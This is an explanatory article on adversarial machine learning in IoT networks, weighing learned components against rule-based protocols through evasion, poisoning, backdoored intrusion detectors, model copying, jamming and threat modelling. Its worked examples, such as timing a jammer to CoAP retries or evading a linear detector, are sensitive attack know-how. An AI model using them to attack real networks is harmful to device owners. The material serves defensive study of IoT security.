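# Adversarial attacks on learned Internet of Things systems, compared with rule-based protocols

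## Rules and learned components in Internet of Things systems

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects that exchange data over a network, such as thermostats, electricity meters, door locks and factory sensors. Each contains a small computer and either a sensor to measure something or an actuator to move or switch something, and usually also has a radio. For most of the field's history, engineers have built these systems from rule-based components, which follow written steps, thresholds and lists to determine when a device transmits, which path its data take and which traffic a network blocks. A growing number of designs instead use learned components, which acquire their behaviour through training on data or trial and error.

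Attackers can exploit both rule-based and learned components. For example, a jammer can use a published transmission rule, and a forger can craft inputs that make a trained model fail. The security gap is the difference in performance between a learned and a rule-based component that do the same job and face the same attacker. It can favour either component, and measuring it requires knowing which job they share and how each came to behave as it does.

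### The path of one sensor reading

A refrigerated warehouse might have a temperature sensor and a compressor that should start when the air gets too warm. The sensor and compressor communicate through a shared radio channel, several devices that relay packets, a gateway that joins the local network to the internet, and a server.

The sensor must first get its packet onto the channel. If two devices within range of the same receiver transmit at once, their packets collide and the receiver usually loses both. *Evolution of MAC Protocols in the Machine Learning Decade* (Hussien, Taj-Eddin and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic rules for sharing a channel, a task called medium access. Under ALOHA, a device transmits as soon as it has a packet and tries again if the packet fails to arrive. Under carrier-sense protocols, the device listens first. If the channel is busy, it waits a random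 time before listening again, and the range of waiting times grows with each attempt. Many IoT radios use a version called CSMA/CA (carrier-sense multiple access with collision avoidance). A learned component can set the transmission times instead. *AI-Enabled Bit-Mapping Medium Access Control Protocol for Intelligent and Energy-Efficient IoT Networks* (2026) describes predictive methods that use regularities in past traffic to schedule transmissions ahead of time. Learned models can also select the frequency channel and the transmission power, two of the many uses that Xue, Qu and colleagues survey in *Data-Driven Next-Generation Wireless Networking* (2023).

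*The Constrained Application Protocol (CoAP)* (Shelby, Hartke and Bormann, 2014) specifies a messaging protocol for small devices. It has a simple rule that a sensor resends a message if no acknowledgement comes back. By default, the device waits up to 3 seconds before the first repeat, then up to 6, 12 and 24 seconds before the next three, and gives up after four repeats (ManKier, *coap_recovery*). A learned controller can instead set the number of repeats based on recent losses, as Dimmer does in low-power networks.

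The warehouse is too large for one radio hop, so the packet needs a route. *The Minimum Rank with Hysteresis Objective Function* (Gnawali and Levis, 2012) defines the standard rule for choosing one in RPL, a routing protocol for low-power networks. Each device estimates how many transmissions a packet will need to reach a neighbour, adds the neighbour's reported estimate for the rest of the path, and picks the neighbour with the lowest total. To prevent constant switching, the recommended settings make a device keep its current neighbour unless another path would save at least 1.5 transmissions. A device whose path needs 5 transmissions ignores an alternative that needs 4 and accepts one that needs 3.4. A learned router replaces this comparison with estimates it builds by trying neighbours and recording what happens to the packets.

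At the gateway, the network has to establish who sent the packet and whether the traffic is harmless. To identify the sender, a rule can check a credential or compare the signal's strength with an expected value. Xue and colleagues describe one learned alternative, a neural network that recognises a transmitter by its hardware's small frequency errors, which are hard to imitate. To check the traffic, a rule-based intrusion detector matches packets against signatures (written patterns of known attacks), while a learned detector is trained on examples of normal or malicious traffic.

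The reading then reaches the server, where an if-then rule starts the compressor if the temperature stays above 5 °C for ten minutes. The command travels back through the same kinds of links to the actuator. A trained controller can make this decision instead of the rule, and in some homes a language-model assistant turns a spoken request into commands for appliances.

### Classifiers and their errors

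A learned component passes through two stages, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls training and deployment. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In deployment, the model computes outputs for new inputs, which is called inference. The parameters of a neural network are mostly weights. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. When the training examples include the correct answers, the algorithm changes the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from those answers.

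A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The learned detector at the gateway is a classifier with two classes, harmless and malicious. It raises a false alarm when it flags harmless traffic, and a missed detection occurs when it lets an attack through. Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so an operator who lowers the threshold to catch more attacks also gets more false alarms.

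This trade-off is harsh when attacks are rare. Suppose a gateway handles a million connections a day and 100 of them are malicious. A detector that catches all 100 but wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless connections will produce about 1,000 false alarms, ten for every real attack. NIST notes that this kind of detection needs very low rates of both false alarms and missed attacks, and that trying to achieve both leaves models open to attack. Signature lists make the same two kinds of error, which makes the two designs easier to compare.

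### Reinforcement learning

Designers rarely have a list of correct answers for channel access and routing, so they often use reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from the results of its own actions. At each step the controller observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the outcome. Its policy maps observations to actions, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the reward collected over time.

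One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. This is the Q-function. After each step the controller updates it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the state that follows. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. If α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, the old estimate is 2 and the best value in the next state is 3, a reward of 4 raises the estimate to 4.35 and a reward of −3 lowers it to 0.85.

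Meyer and Turau (2021) applied this method in *QMA* to the warehouse sensor's first problem, when to transmit. QMA divides time into a repeating cycle of subslots, 54 in one application, and the state is the number of the current subslot. In each subslot, a device with a packet to send can wait, check the channel and send if it is free, or send immediately. Sending immediately gives a reward of 4 if it succeeds and −3 if it fails. Checking first gives a slightly smaller reward on success and a slightly smaller penalty on failure, and waiting gives a reward of 2 if the device overhears another device's packet. With 54 states and three actions, the Q-function is a table of 162 numbers.

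Because all the devices learn at once, a collision may only mean that a neighbour was trying a random action. QMA therefore modifies the standard update so that one bad result lowers a table entry by at most a small fixed penalty. Over many cycles the devices settle into different subslots without receiving a schedule. A device cannot distinguish a neighbour's transmission from outside interference or an overloaded receiver, so its table adapts to all three in the same way.

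Meyer and Turau simulated two senders that share a receiver but are out of range of each other, so listening before sending does little good. When each sender generated 25 packets per second, QMA delivered 97% of them and two standard variants of CSMA/CA delivered less than 3.5%. However, the listening rule is bound to do badly in this setting, and the comparison did not include the usual rule-based remedy, a short request-and-reply exchange before each packet. The difference shrank in lighter traffic, where QMA's packets also waited slightly longer. QMA also needs traffic with some pattern to learn. The simulation included no attacks on either protocol, so the result concerns reliability, which is how well a component keeps working under disturbances that nobody designed to harm it.

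### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model give the wrong output. The best-known cases are photographs that look unchanged to a person but that a classifier mislabels. NIST points out that attackers have less freedom with network traffic, because the altered packets must still obey the constraints of the application. An intruder may be able to add delays or padding to an attack, but the attack must still work.

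Adversarial training is the main defence. The designer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answer for the attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal in one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Training chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average loss after an attacker has made each loss as large as possible. Here x is the input, y is its correct label, and L is the loss. The attacker adds a change δ to the input from a set S of permitted changes. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice, the designer approximates the inner maximisation by changing the input in several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, bringing the total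 change back into S whenever it falls outside, and then updates the weights on the result.

A low value of the formula implies robustness only to the changes in S, so a traffic classifier trained against added delays may still fail against padding. Even robustness to the changes in S is hard to achieve. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues' best model was 46% accurate against their strongest attacks. Robustness has since improved, but with some loss of accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared the ten most robust image models in each of its categories with the median ordinary model and found them 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate on such images. These figures are for images, and the loss could be quite different for IoT traffic or radio signals.

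### Why designers turn to learning

Written rules contain numbers that somebody has to choose. Gnawali and Levis state that the best values for their routing rule depend on the deployment. The developers of Contiki-NG, an open-source operating system for small devices, changed the standard's values. Contiki-NG switches routes for a saving of 0.75 transmissions, half the standard's figure, and accepts links that need up to eight transmissions, where the standard's limit is four. Neither setting will necessarily suit a warehouse where forklifts move metal racks all day. Repeating the tuning for every site is expensive, and the best values can change after the engineers have left.

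Some behaviour is also hard to describe by hand. Sagduyu, Shi and colleagues (2020) argue in *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning* that learning can capture properties of radio signals that hand-made models miss, and they list device identification and intrusion detection among its uses.

Learned systems still need hand tuning. Meyer and Turau chose QMA's rewards through many experiments. When they raised the reward for a successful immediate transmission to 8, every device learned to transmit in every subslot, which is a very poor policy for a shared channel.

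Rule-based protocols can also adapt to changing conditions. The routing rule recalculates its costs whenever measurements of the links change. The IETF's *Fast-Slow RTO and CC Algorithm* (2023) describes two written rules for CoAP. The default starts each exchange with a timer of 2 to 3 seconds, however slow the network has been, while an alternative called CoCoA measures how long replies take and adjusts the timer. Engineers wrote both rules, including how CoCoA responds to each measurement. Many learned components, by comparison, stop changing once deployed. Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues (2026), in *What changes after deployment?*, report that designers of models for very small devices have mostly trained them on larger machines and used the devices only to run them. Such models often perform worse in the field because the data there differ from the training data.

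Many designs combine rules with learned components. QMA learns a table that it uses to decide when to transmit, but engineers wrote its channel check, its retransmission limit and a separate table that sets how often a device tries a random action. An attack on QMA might exploit the learned table or any of the parts engineers wrote, and a fair comparison has to establish which part it exploits.

### What small devices can hold

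A device's capacity limits which rules and learned components it can run. *Terminology for Constrained-Node Networks* (Bormann, 2026) sorts devices into rough classes by their working memory (RAM) and program storage (flash), both measured in KiB (units of 1,024 bytes).

| Class | RAM | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | far below 10 KiB | far below 100 KiB |
| 1 | about 10 KiB | about 100 KiB |
| 2 | about 50 KiB | about 250 KiB |
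| 3 | about 100 KiB | about 500–1,000 KiB |
| 4 | about 300–1,000 KiB | about 1,000–2,000 KiB |
| 15 (such as a Raspberry Pi) | 0.5–1 GiB | ample |

QMA's 162 numbers take up very little of this memory. A neural network needs more, because its intermediate results must fit in RAM and its program in flash. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) reports working memory of 76 to 254 KB for networks on microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside most sensors. The larger networks need a Class 4 device. Processor speed and energy are also limited. According to *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025), microcontrollers often run at 20 to 200 MHz and on milliwatts or less, so that a coin cell can last for months or years. They can still recognise a spoken keyword or flag an unusual reading. These limits may not ease much as chips improve, because, as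 Bormann observes, makers of small devices tend to use improvements to reduce cost and power consumption.

Training a model on the device is even more demanding. Pavan and colleagues identify RAM as the limiting resource, since it must hold the parameters, the incoming data and the intermediate results of learning at the same time. Correct labels are also scarce once a device is deployed, and nobody can test the updated model before it goes into use.

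Defences face the same limits. Adversarial training is slow, but a designer can do it on a large computer beforehand. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary inputs, so the device has to store and run a larger model. A designer can move the model to the gateway or the server, where memory is plentiful, but the sensor's decisions then take longer and depend on a radio link that an attacker can jam.

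## Why learning adds ways to attack

An attacker can target a rule-based component by studying its thresholds, tampering with its measurements or taking over the device that runs it. The same methods work against a learned component. According to NIST, learned components are more exposed because machine learning is statistical and based on data, which lets attackers corrupt the training data as well as the inputs to a finished model. This added exposure has several causes, some of which also apply to rules.

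### Boundaries that nobody wrote

A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs it assigns to one class from those it assigns to another. In a rule such as "alert above 100 packets per second", the boundary is a number in a configuration file. Training a detector puts the boundary wherever it separates the training examples well, and the boundary is recorded only in the detector's weights. NIST warns that organisations may be unable to audit such weights for vulnerabilities as they can open-source software.

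The fitted boundary rarely matches the true boundary between harmless and harmful traffic. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows when this mismatch helps an attacker in the simple case where both boundaries are flat. If a malicious input lies closer to the fitted boundary than to the true one, a small change can move it across the fitted boundary while it remains an attack. In an evasion attack, the attacker makes such a change and submits the result, called an adversarial example, to a model in use.

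### How small shifts add up

Such changes are easier to find when a model has many inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why with a linear model, whose score is simply the weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε, always in the direction that does the most harm. If the weights have an average size of m, the score moves by

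$$\Delta = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

The limit on each shift stays the same however many inputs there are, but the effect on the score grows with their number.

Suppose a linear detector uses 100 numbers, called features, to describe a connection, each normalised to run from 0 to 1. Each feature has a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, and the detector raises an alert when the weighted score is above zero. A malicious connection scores 0.4. The attacker shifts each feature by 0.05, a twentieth of its range, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. The score falls by 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5, to −0.1, and the detector raises no alert. An attacker who could change only one feature would have to move it by 4, four times its range.

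Random disturbances of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin toss decides the direction of each shift, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.05, an eighth of the margin. A detector can therefore be very reliable under noise and still fail against someone who knows the signs of its weights. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same in neural networks that read handwritten digits, where their attack caused errors on 89.4% of images. Training on randomly disturbed images left the error rate under attack at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while adversarial training cut it to 17.9%. A simpler model, a linear classifier that confused threes and sevens 1.6% of the time, was wrong on 99% of images after the attack shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range.

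In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole input. They proved that when those weights are random and the input has d numbers, a shift of about 1/√d of the input's length as a vector, up to a constant factor, is usually enough to flip the decision. This fraction shrinks as d grows. Training could change the result, however. Researchers still disagree about why trained networks are so easy to fool, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) lists the linear account as one of three explanations.

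A hundred features is a realistic number for a gateway. *Kitsune*, a detector that Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) designed for simple routers, computes 115 for every packet: 23 statistics, each taken over five time windows from 100 milliseconds to one minute. Many of these features are correlated, so an attacker who delays one packet changes dozens of them at once, some perhaps in a direction that doesn't help the attack. The example is therefore the attacker's best case, because it lets the attacker choose all 100 shifts freely.

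An attacker can also evade the rule "alert above 100 packets per second" by slowing from 120 packets per second to 100. But the designer chose the threshold and knows how much this evasion slows the attack. The attacker gives up a sixth of the rate, so a flood of a million packets takes 10,000 seconds instead of about 8,300. If that delay is too small, the designer can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

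The designer of the linear detector can also calculate how far an attacker must shift each feature to evade detection, which here is more than 0.04. But nobody chose that threshold, and it varies between connections. It also doesn't measure how much harm the attacker must give up, which may be very little. For a deep network, the required shift is difficult even to calculate.

However, the rule's designer knows what an attacker must give up for only one method of evasion. If the rule counts packets per device, an attacker with two devices can send 60 packets from each and keep the full rate.

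### Training data as an input

A poisoning attack corrupts the data or rewards from which a model learns. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that attackers seldom have access to an existing training database but can often supply new data that ends up in it. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) warned in *Antidote* that training a detector to learn what is normal by watching a network invites manipulation. One such detector, Kitsune, learns from local traffic during a period that its operator assumes to be free of attacks, then sets its alert threshold from the largest error it made on any packet in that period. A single sufficiently strange packet during that period would raise the threshold and make the detector more tolerant from then on.

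Some poisoning leaves a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger pattern that the attacker chose. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, altered records in a public dataset of network traffic and trained a neural network on the result. One altered record in 100,000 was enough for an effective backdoor, and the model's accuracy on ordinary traffic hardly changed. Triggers based on the time between packets worked best, while those based on packet rates needed more poisoned records.

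A defender who inspects the finished model could easily miss the backdoor. Spelter and colleagues searched for the smallest shift in each feature that would make most attacks look harmless. When one packet-rate feature had a backdoor, it ranked only 21st, behind timing features that nobody had poisoned. Comparing the model with a reference model moved the poisoned features to first or second place, but the reference model needs some data that the defender knows is clean.

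Retraining gives the attacker further opportunities. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested classifiers that update themselves after every record of IoT traffic. When 40% of the training labels were false, the accuracy of one classifier, a group of decision trees, fell from 89.8% to 19.1%. Two single-tree classifiers stayed at 94.2%, but a classifier that always gave the most common answer would score the same, so they may have learned little that false labels could damage. An attacker would also struggle to control 40% of the labels in most networks. *METANOIA* (2025) describes a detector that replays earlier traffic to avoid forgetting it, and acknowledges that this makes the detector more sensitive to poisoning.

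Some poisoning attacks fail. In *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026), three participants trained a shared intrusion detector, and one of them flipped 60% of its labels. That participant's own accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the shared detector's accuracy held steady. The shared detector pooled decision trees from all three participants, and a method that averages the participants' model weights might be more vulnerable. For some simple detectors, the designer can calculate the risk beforehand. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds on what a poisoning attack can achieve against a detector that measures each input's distance from an average.

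### Copying visible behaviour

In an exploratory attack, the attacker trains a model to predict how a learned component will behave. According to *Better Safe Than Never*, a survey of attacks on IoT models, the attacker can get training data by submitting inputs and recording the outputs, or by observing pairs of inputs and outputs as they occur. Radio makes the second method easy because anyone in range can detect when a device transmits. Sagduyu and colleagues cite work in which attackers learned a system's transmission pattern this way and used it to jam more efficiently.

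An attacker with a copy of the model can test evasions on it without setting off any alarms. The copy need not be exact, since adversarial examples that fool one model often fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made to fool an adversarially trained network also fooled an ordinarily trained one 40.9% of the time. Examples made to fool the ordinarily trained network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time.

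An attacker can read a published rule without doing any of this work. Copying a learned component therefore removes secrecy that most protocols never had, and does not by itself leave the component worse off than a rule. The disadvantage comes from the weaknesses the attacker can find with the copy, such as the small shifts that add up.

### Actions that change later observations

An attacker can use one error by a controller to cause more, because the controller's actions determine what it observes next, whereas a detector's verdict on one packet may have no effect on the next packet.

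Suppose a controller chooses between channels A and B by Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no weight on future rewards. It has been receiving a reward of 4 per packet on A, and would receive 2 on B. An attacker jams one packet on A, and the reward for that packet is −3. The controller's estimate for A drops from 4 to 0.5, so it switches to B. It now learns nothing about A unless it tries a random action. If it tries A once in every 20 packets, a single success would raise the estimate to 2.25 and return the controller to A. But if the attacker jams each of these trials, the controller stays on B. Jamming one packet in 20 therefore cuts the average reward from 4 to 1.75.

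Errors can also accumulate without further action by the attacker. A controller that reaches conditions that were rare in its training has poor estimates for them, so its next action is also more likely to be wrong.

Rule-based protocols also respond to feedback. A jammer can slow down a CoAP sender because each lost transmission lengthens the wait before the next retry, but by default the effect ends with that message. CoCoA carries its delay measurements forward, so an attack on one message can also affect later ones. Components therefore differ in how long they retain the effects of past observations, and the longer they do, the longer a brief attack can influence them.

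### Decisions without a specification

A tester can check the packet-rate rule by sending 101 packets in a second and looking for an alert. A learned detector has known correct answers only for its labelled examples. If the tester alters one slightly, the correct output may be unclear. Goodfellow and colleagues note that ordinary training does not require a model to resist attack, so a model can be trained exactly as planned and still be vulnerable. For problems with well-separated classes, they suggest a partial specification, which is that a classifier should not change its answer when every input value changes by less than its sensor can resolve.

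Formal verification can prove that a system meets such a requirement for all permitted inputs. According to NIST, it takes a lot of resources, and researchers have yet to extend it to the large models now in use. Test results for one version of a model may also be a poor guide to another. To fit a model onto a small device, designers often store its weights in 8 bits instead of 32. NIST reports that these compressed models inherit the originals' weaknesses and add new ones, because the lower precision amplifies errors.

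The test with 101 packets confirms that the rule works as written, but it cannot show whether 101 packets per second is an attack. Neither the rule nor the learned model fully defines malicious traffic.

### Weaknesses of fixed protocols

Fixed protocols can also be manipulated, because their rules are usually public and their behaviour is predictable. With CoAP's longest default waits, the five transmissions of a message start at 0, 3, 9, 21 and 45 seconds. A jammer that listens for each attempt can block the message by hitting only those five packets, which takes 20 milliseconds of jamming if each packet lasts 4 milliseconds. The same attack will work on every sensor that keeps the default settings.

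Learned components can be as uniform as rule-based protocols. Most designers train models for small devices on a larger machine, so a manufacturer can install the same weights in thousands of products. Detectors that learn on site, as Kitsune does, will differ from one network to the next, but this protects them less than it might because an attack built against one model can also work on another.

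*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) reports that written rules still dominate detection in companies, but a well-tuned rule can quickly become obsolete. Until experts retune it, the designer's estimate of how hard it is to evade may no longer hold.

The number of published attacks on learned components is poor evidence about the security gap between learned and rule-based systems. Ibitoye, Abou-Khamis and colleagues (2019) expressly exclude attacks on rule-based systems from their survey, *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks Against Machine Learning in Network Security*. Even for learned detectors, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) finds few studies that compare attacks, models and defences under the same conditions.

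### New and inherited weaknesses

Attackers were jamming signals, forging measurements and staying just below thresholds before systems had learned components. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* lists jamming, fake data, captured devices and replayed messages among the threats to sensors and actuators, and none of these requires a trained model. Sagduyu and colleagues attribute jamming to the shared radio medium, which every wireless design uses. Packets that a learned channel selector loses to a jammer count against learning only if a rule would have lost fewer to the same jammer.

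Learning introduces a new kind of weakness, decision boundaries that nobody can read. It also makes copying a useful attack, which it would not be against a published rule. Poisoning is new too, although it has a precedent. In some radio networks, devices report whether a channel is busy and a rule combines their reports, so a dishonest device can mislead the others. Sagduyu and colleagues describe the poisoning of learned spectrum sensing as a generalisation of this attack. False reports distort a majority vote only while they continue, but a model trained on them can keep giving wrong answers after the attacker leaves, until someone retrains it on clean data.

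Evasion is partly an old attack and partly one that learning added. Attackers could already evade a rule-based detector by slowing from 120 packets per second to 100, but learned detectors made it possible to evade detection by spreading small changes across 100 features.

### What encryption and authentication leave open

Encryption hides a message's contents from anyone without the key. Message authentication lets the receiver detect a message that an outsider has forged or altered. Both help protect learned components. For example, authentication prevents an outsider from adding forged sensor readings to the training data. But neither helps much against an attacker who acts on the physical channel or through a legitimate device.

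A jammer destroys a packet before the receiver can check it. An eavesdropper who cannot read a packet can usually still observe its timing, length and signal strength, which may be enough to copy a transmission policy. A model that identifies transmitters by their radio waveform does so before decryption, so an attacker can interfere with the waveform directly.

Data can also be false when the sensors and their keys work as intended. If someone holds a heater against the warehouse sensor, the sensor sends a wrong temperature in a correctly authenticated packet. The if-then rule starts the compressor, and a learned controller may do the same but also keep the reading as training data. An attacker who captures the sensor has its keys and can send any reading.

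The problem is more serious in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a server and keeping their data private. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that the server cannot see how each device trains, so a participant can submit a corrupted update. Encrypting the updates does not prevent this. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) simulated poisoning through encrypted updates at a 50% attack rate. In that simulation, an IoT intrusion detector protected only by encryption performed worse than one whose server also audited the updates.

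## Threat models and measures of the gap

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker. The *SecureDyn-FL* simulation, for example, assumed a 50% attack rate. An attacker who controlled one device in a hundred might barely have affected the detector, while one who knew how the server audits updates might have done more damage. Different threat models can lead two studies of the same detector to opposite results, and can also reverse the sign of the security gap between a learned and a rule-based component.

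### The parts of a threat model

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, classify attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of learning at which the attack takes place. A threat model for IoT also needs a budget, because an attacker has only so much transmission power and so many captured devices. For the refrigerated warehouse, a threat model might look like this:

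| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What counts as success? | The compressor stays off while the air warms |
| Knowledge | What does the attacker know about the component? | The make of the controller, but not its weights |
| Access | Where can the attacker interfere? | One captured temperature sensor |
| Timing | When does the attack take place? | While the controller is in use |
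| Budget | How much can the attacker spend? | Ten false readings a day |

The taxonomy divides attackers' goals into three kinds. An integrity violation makes a component give an output that suits the attacker, such as a missed attack or an unsafe action. An availability breakdown denies other users timely service, for example by reducing throughput. A flood of false alarms can have a similar effect if staff stop reading the alerts. A privacy compromise reveals information about the model or its training data, so the taxonomy includes model copying in this category.

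A drained battery is also a loss of availability. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, which use inputs that make a neural network compute for longer. Researchers developed these attacks for image and language models. But an attacker can also drain a sensor that has no learned component. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* lists sleep deprivation as a threat to sensors. In this attack, the attacker keeps a device awake until its battery runs down.

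A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can only observe the model's behaviour. Gray-box attackers fall in between. In network security, for instance, they may know which features a detector computes but not its weights. White-box tests show how a component performs against the worst possible attacker, who also knows about any defences. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which 13 published defences each failed against an attack designed for it.

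A study that compares a black-box attack on a learned controller with an attack on a published rule gives the learned controller an advantage, because the attacker can read the rule but not the controller's weights. This comparison is reasonable only if the weights would stay secret, and an attacker may be able to buy the same device and read them out.

The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities. With the first five, an attacker can control the training data, control the model's parameters, control the inputs it receives in use, control its source code, or query it. The sixth, called label limit, is a restriction, because the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels. This restriction is common in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared database but antivirus software labels it. An attacker who captures a sensor can gain control of some inputs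 and some training data.

An attacker can use a model's retraining to prepare for a later attack on the model in use. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors in industrial plants that operators retrain on recent data because the signals drift as the plant ages. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals that corrupted sensors will produce later. The detector learns to treat these signals as normal, so it doesn't detect the later attack. A threat model that covers only the finished detector would leave out the attack on retraining.

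Query budgets are hard to compare across fields. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. An attacker can easily send that many to an online image service, but an intrusion detector might raise an alarm long before the thousandth query. *A Holistic Review* therefore includes attackers who can make only a few queries before the defender notices them.

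Real attackers may also use much simpler methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing page detector, which had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by computing an optimal change. Testing against an optimising attacker is still useful as a worst case, but that attacker's success rate doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed in practice.

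### What changes over the air

Most research on evasion started with images, where the attacker can set every pixel. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers*, explain why radio is harder. They consider a transmitter that uses a neural network to decide whether a channel is idle. An attacker wants the network to miss another device's signal, so that the transmitter sends at the same time. The network receives

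$$r = H_{bt}\,x + H_{at}\,\delta + n$$

Here x is the other device's signal, δ is the attacker's and n is noise. H_bt and H_at describe how x and δ, respectively, change on their way to the transmitter, as they weaken and reflect off walls. The attacker chooses δ, but the network receives it as H_at δ.

Misjudging the length of the signal's path can reverse the effect of an attack. At 2.4 GHz, a frequency that many IoT radios use, half a wavelength is about 6 cm. If the signal travels only along a direct path and the attacker misjudges its length by that much, every shift arrives with the opposite sign. In the linear detector of the previous section, shifts meant to lower the score would raise it. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) confirms that attacks designed without accounting for the channel fail at limited power, and that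 an attack designed for one receiver does not work on another.

The attacker also has to build a copy of the network without querying it. In Kim and colleagues' set-up, the attacker listens to the other device and watches the transmitter. If the transmitter sends, its network must have classified the channel as idle, which gives the attacker a label. But a transmitter with nothing to send also stays silent, so some labels will be wrong. Kim and colleagues don't simulate these errors. Even with correct labels, the attacker trains its copy on signals that took a different path from those the transmitter received, and the simulated attacks did much worse when the two paths differed.

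Timing is also difficult because the attacker has to detect a packet before interfering with it, so the start of the packet gets through unaltered, as *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) notes. Many studies assume the attacker does not face these problems. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) adds the attack directly at the receiver's antennas with perfect timing, and states that its results show a weakness in the model, not a practical attack.

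An attacker can destroy packets by jamming, without a copy of the learned model or an estimate of the channel. An evasion attack meant to reduce throughput is therefore a new threat only where it needs less power than jamming or is harder to detect.

### Altered features and altered traffic

An attack on traffic has a similar problem, because a detector computes its features from packets and the attacker can change only the packets. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give the standard definitions. Let z be a real object, such as a sequence of packets, let φ(z) be its features, and let g be the classifier. An attacker who wants the classifier to output class t looks for one of the following:

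$$\text{feature space: } g(\varphi(z)+\delta)=t \qquad\qquad \text{problem space: } g(\varphi(T(z)))=t$$

A feature-space attack adds a perturbation δ to the numbers the model receives. A problem-space attack applies a transformation T, such as delaying a packet, to the object itself, and the detector then computes new features from the result. Finding the best δ is often a routine calculation, but there is usually no formula for turning the altered features back into traffic. Many different packet sequences have the same features, and some combinations of features match no possible sequence.

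Suppose an attacker sends five packets with gaps of 10, 10, 10 and 500 milliseconds between them, and a detector treats a short minimum gap as a sign of a flood. In feature space, the attacker could raise the minimum gap to 600 milliseconds and leave the maximum at 500, but no real traffic has a minimum gap larger than its maximum. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) uses this kind of contradiction to show why altered traffic must be valid.

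If the attacker instead lengthens the three short gaps to 400 milliseconds, the traffic is valid, but the whole sequence takes 1,700 milliseconds, up from 530, and the packet rate falls by more than two thirds. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. The slower traffic may no longer overload anything, and Vitorino and colleagues argue that a detector would then be right to call it harmless. They therefore require altered traffic to be coherent with its class as well as valid, so a flood must still be fast enough to do damage.

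Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that any problem-space attack should specify:

- **Available transformations.** An intruder can delay or pad outgoing packets but cannot change the server's replies.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered attack must still do its job.
- **Plausibility.** The result must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive steps that involve no learning, such as a gateway that strips padding.

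An attacker can change the 115 numbers that Kitsune computes by any amount, as long as the traffic meets the four constraints. Changes to a photograph should be small because a person might look at it, but nobody looks at these numbers.

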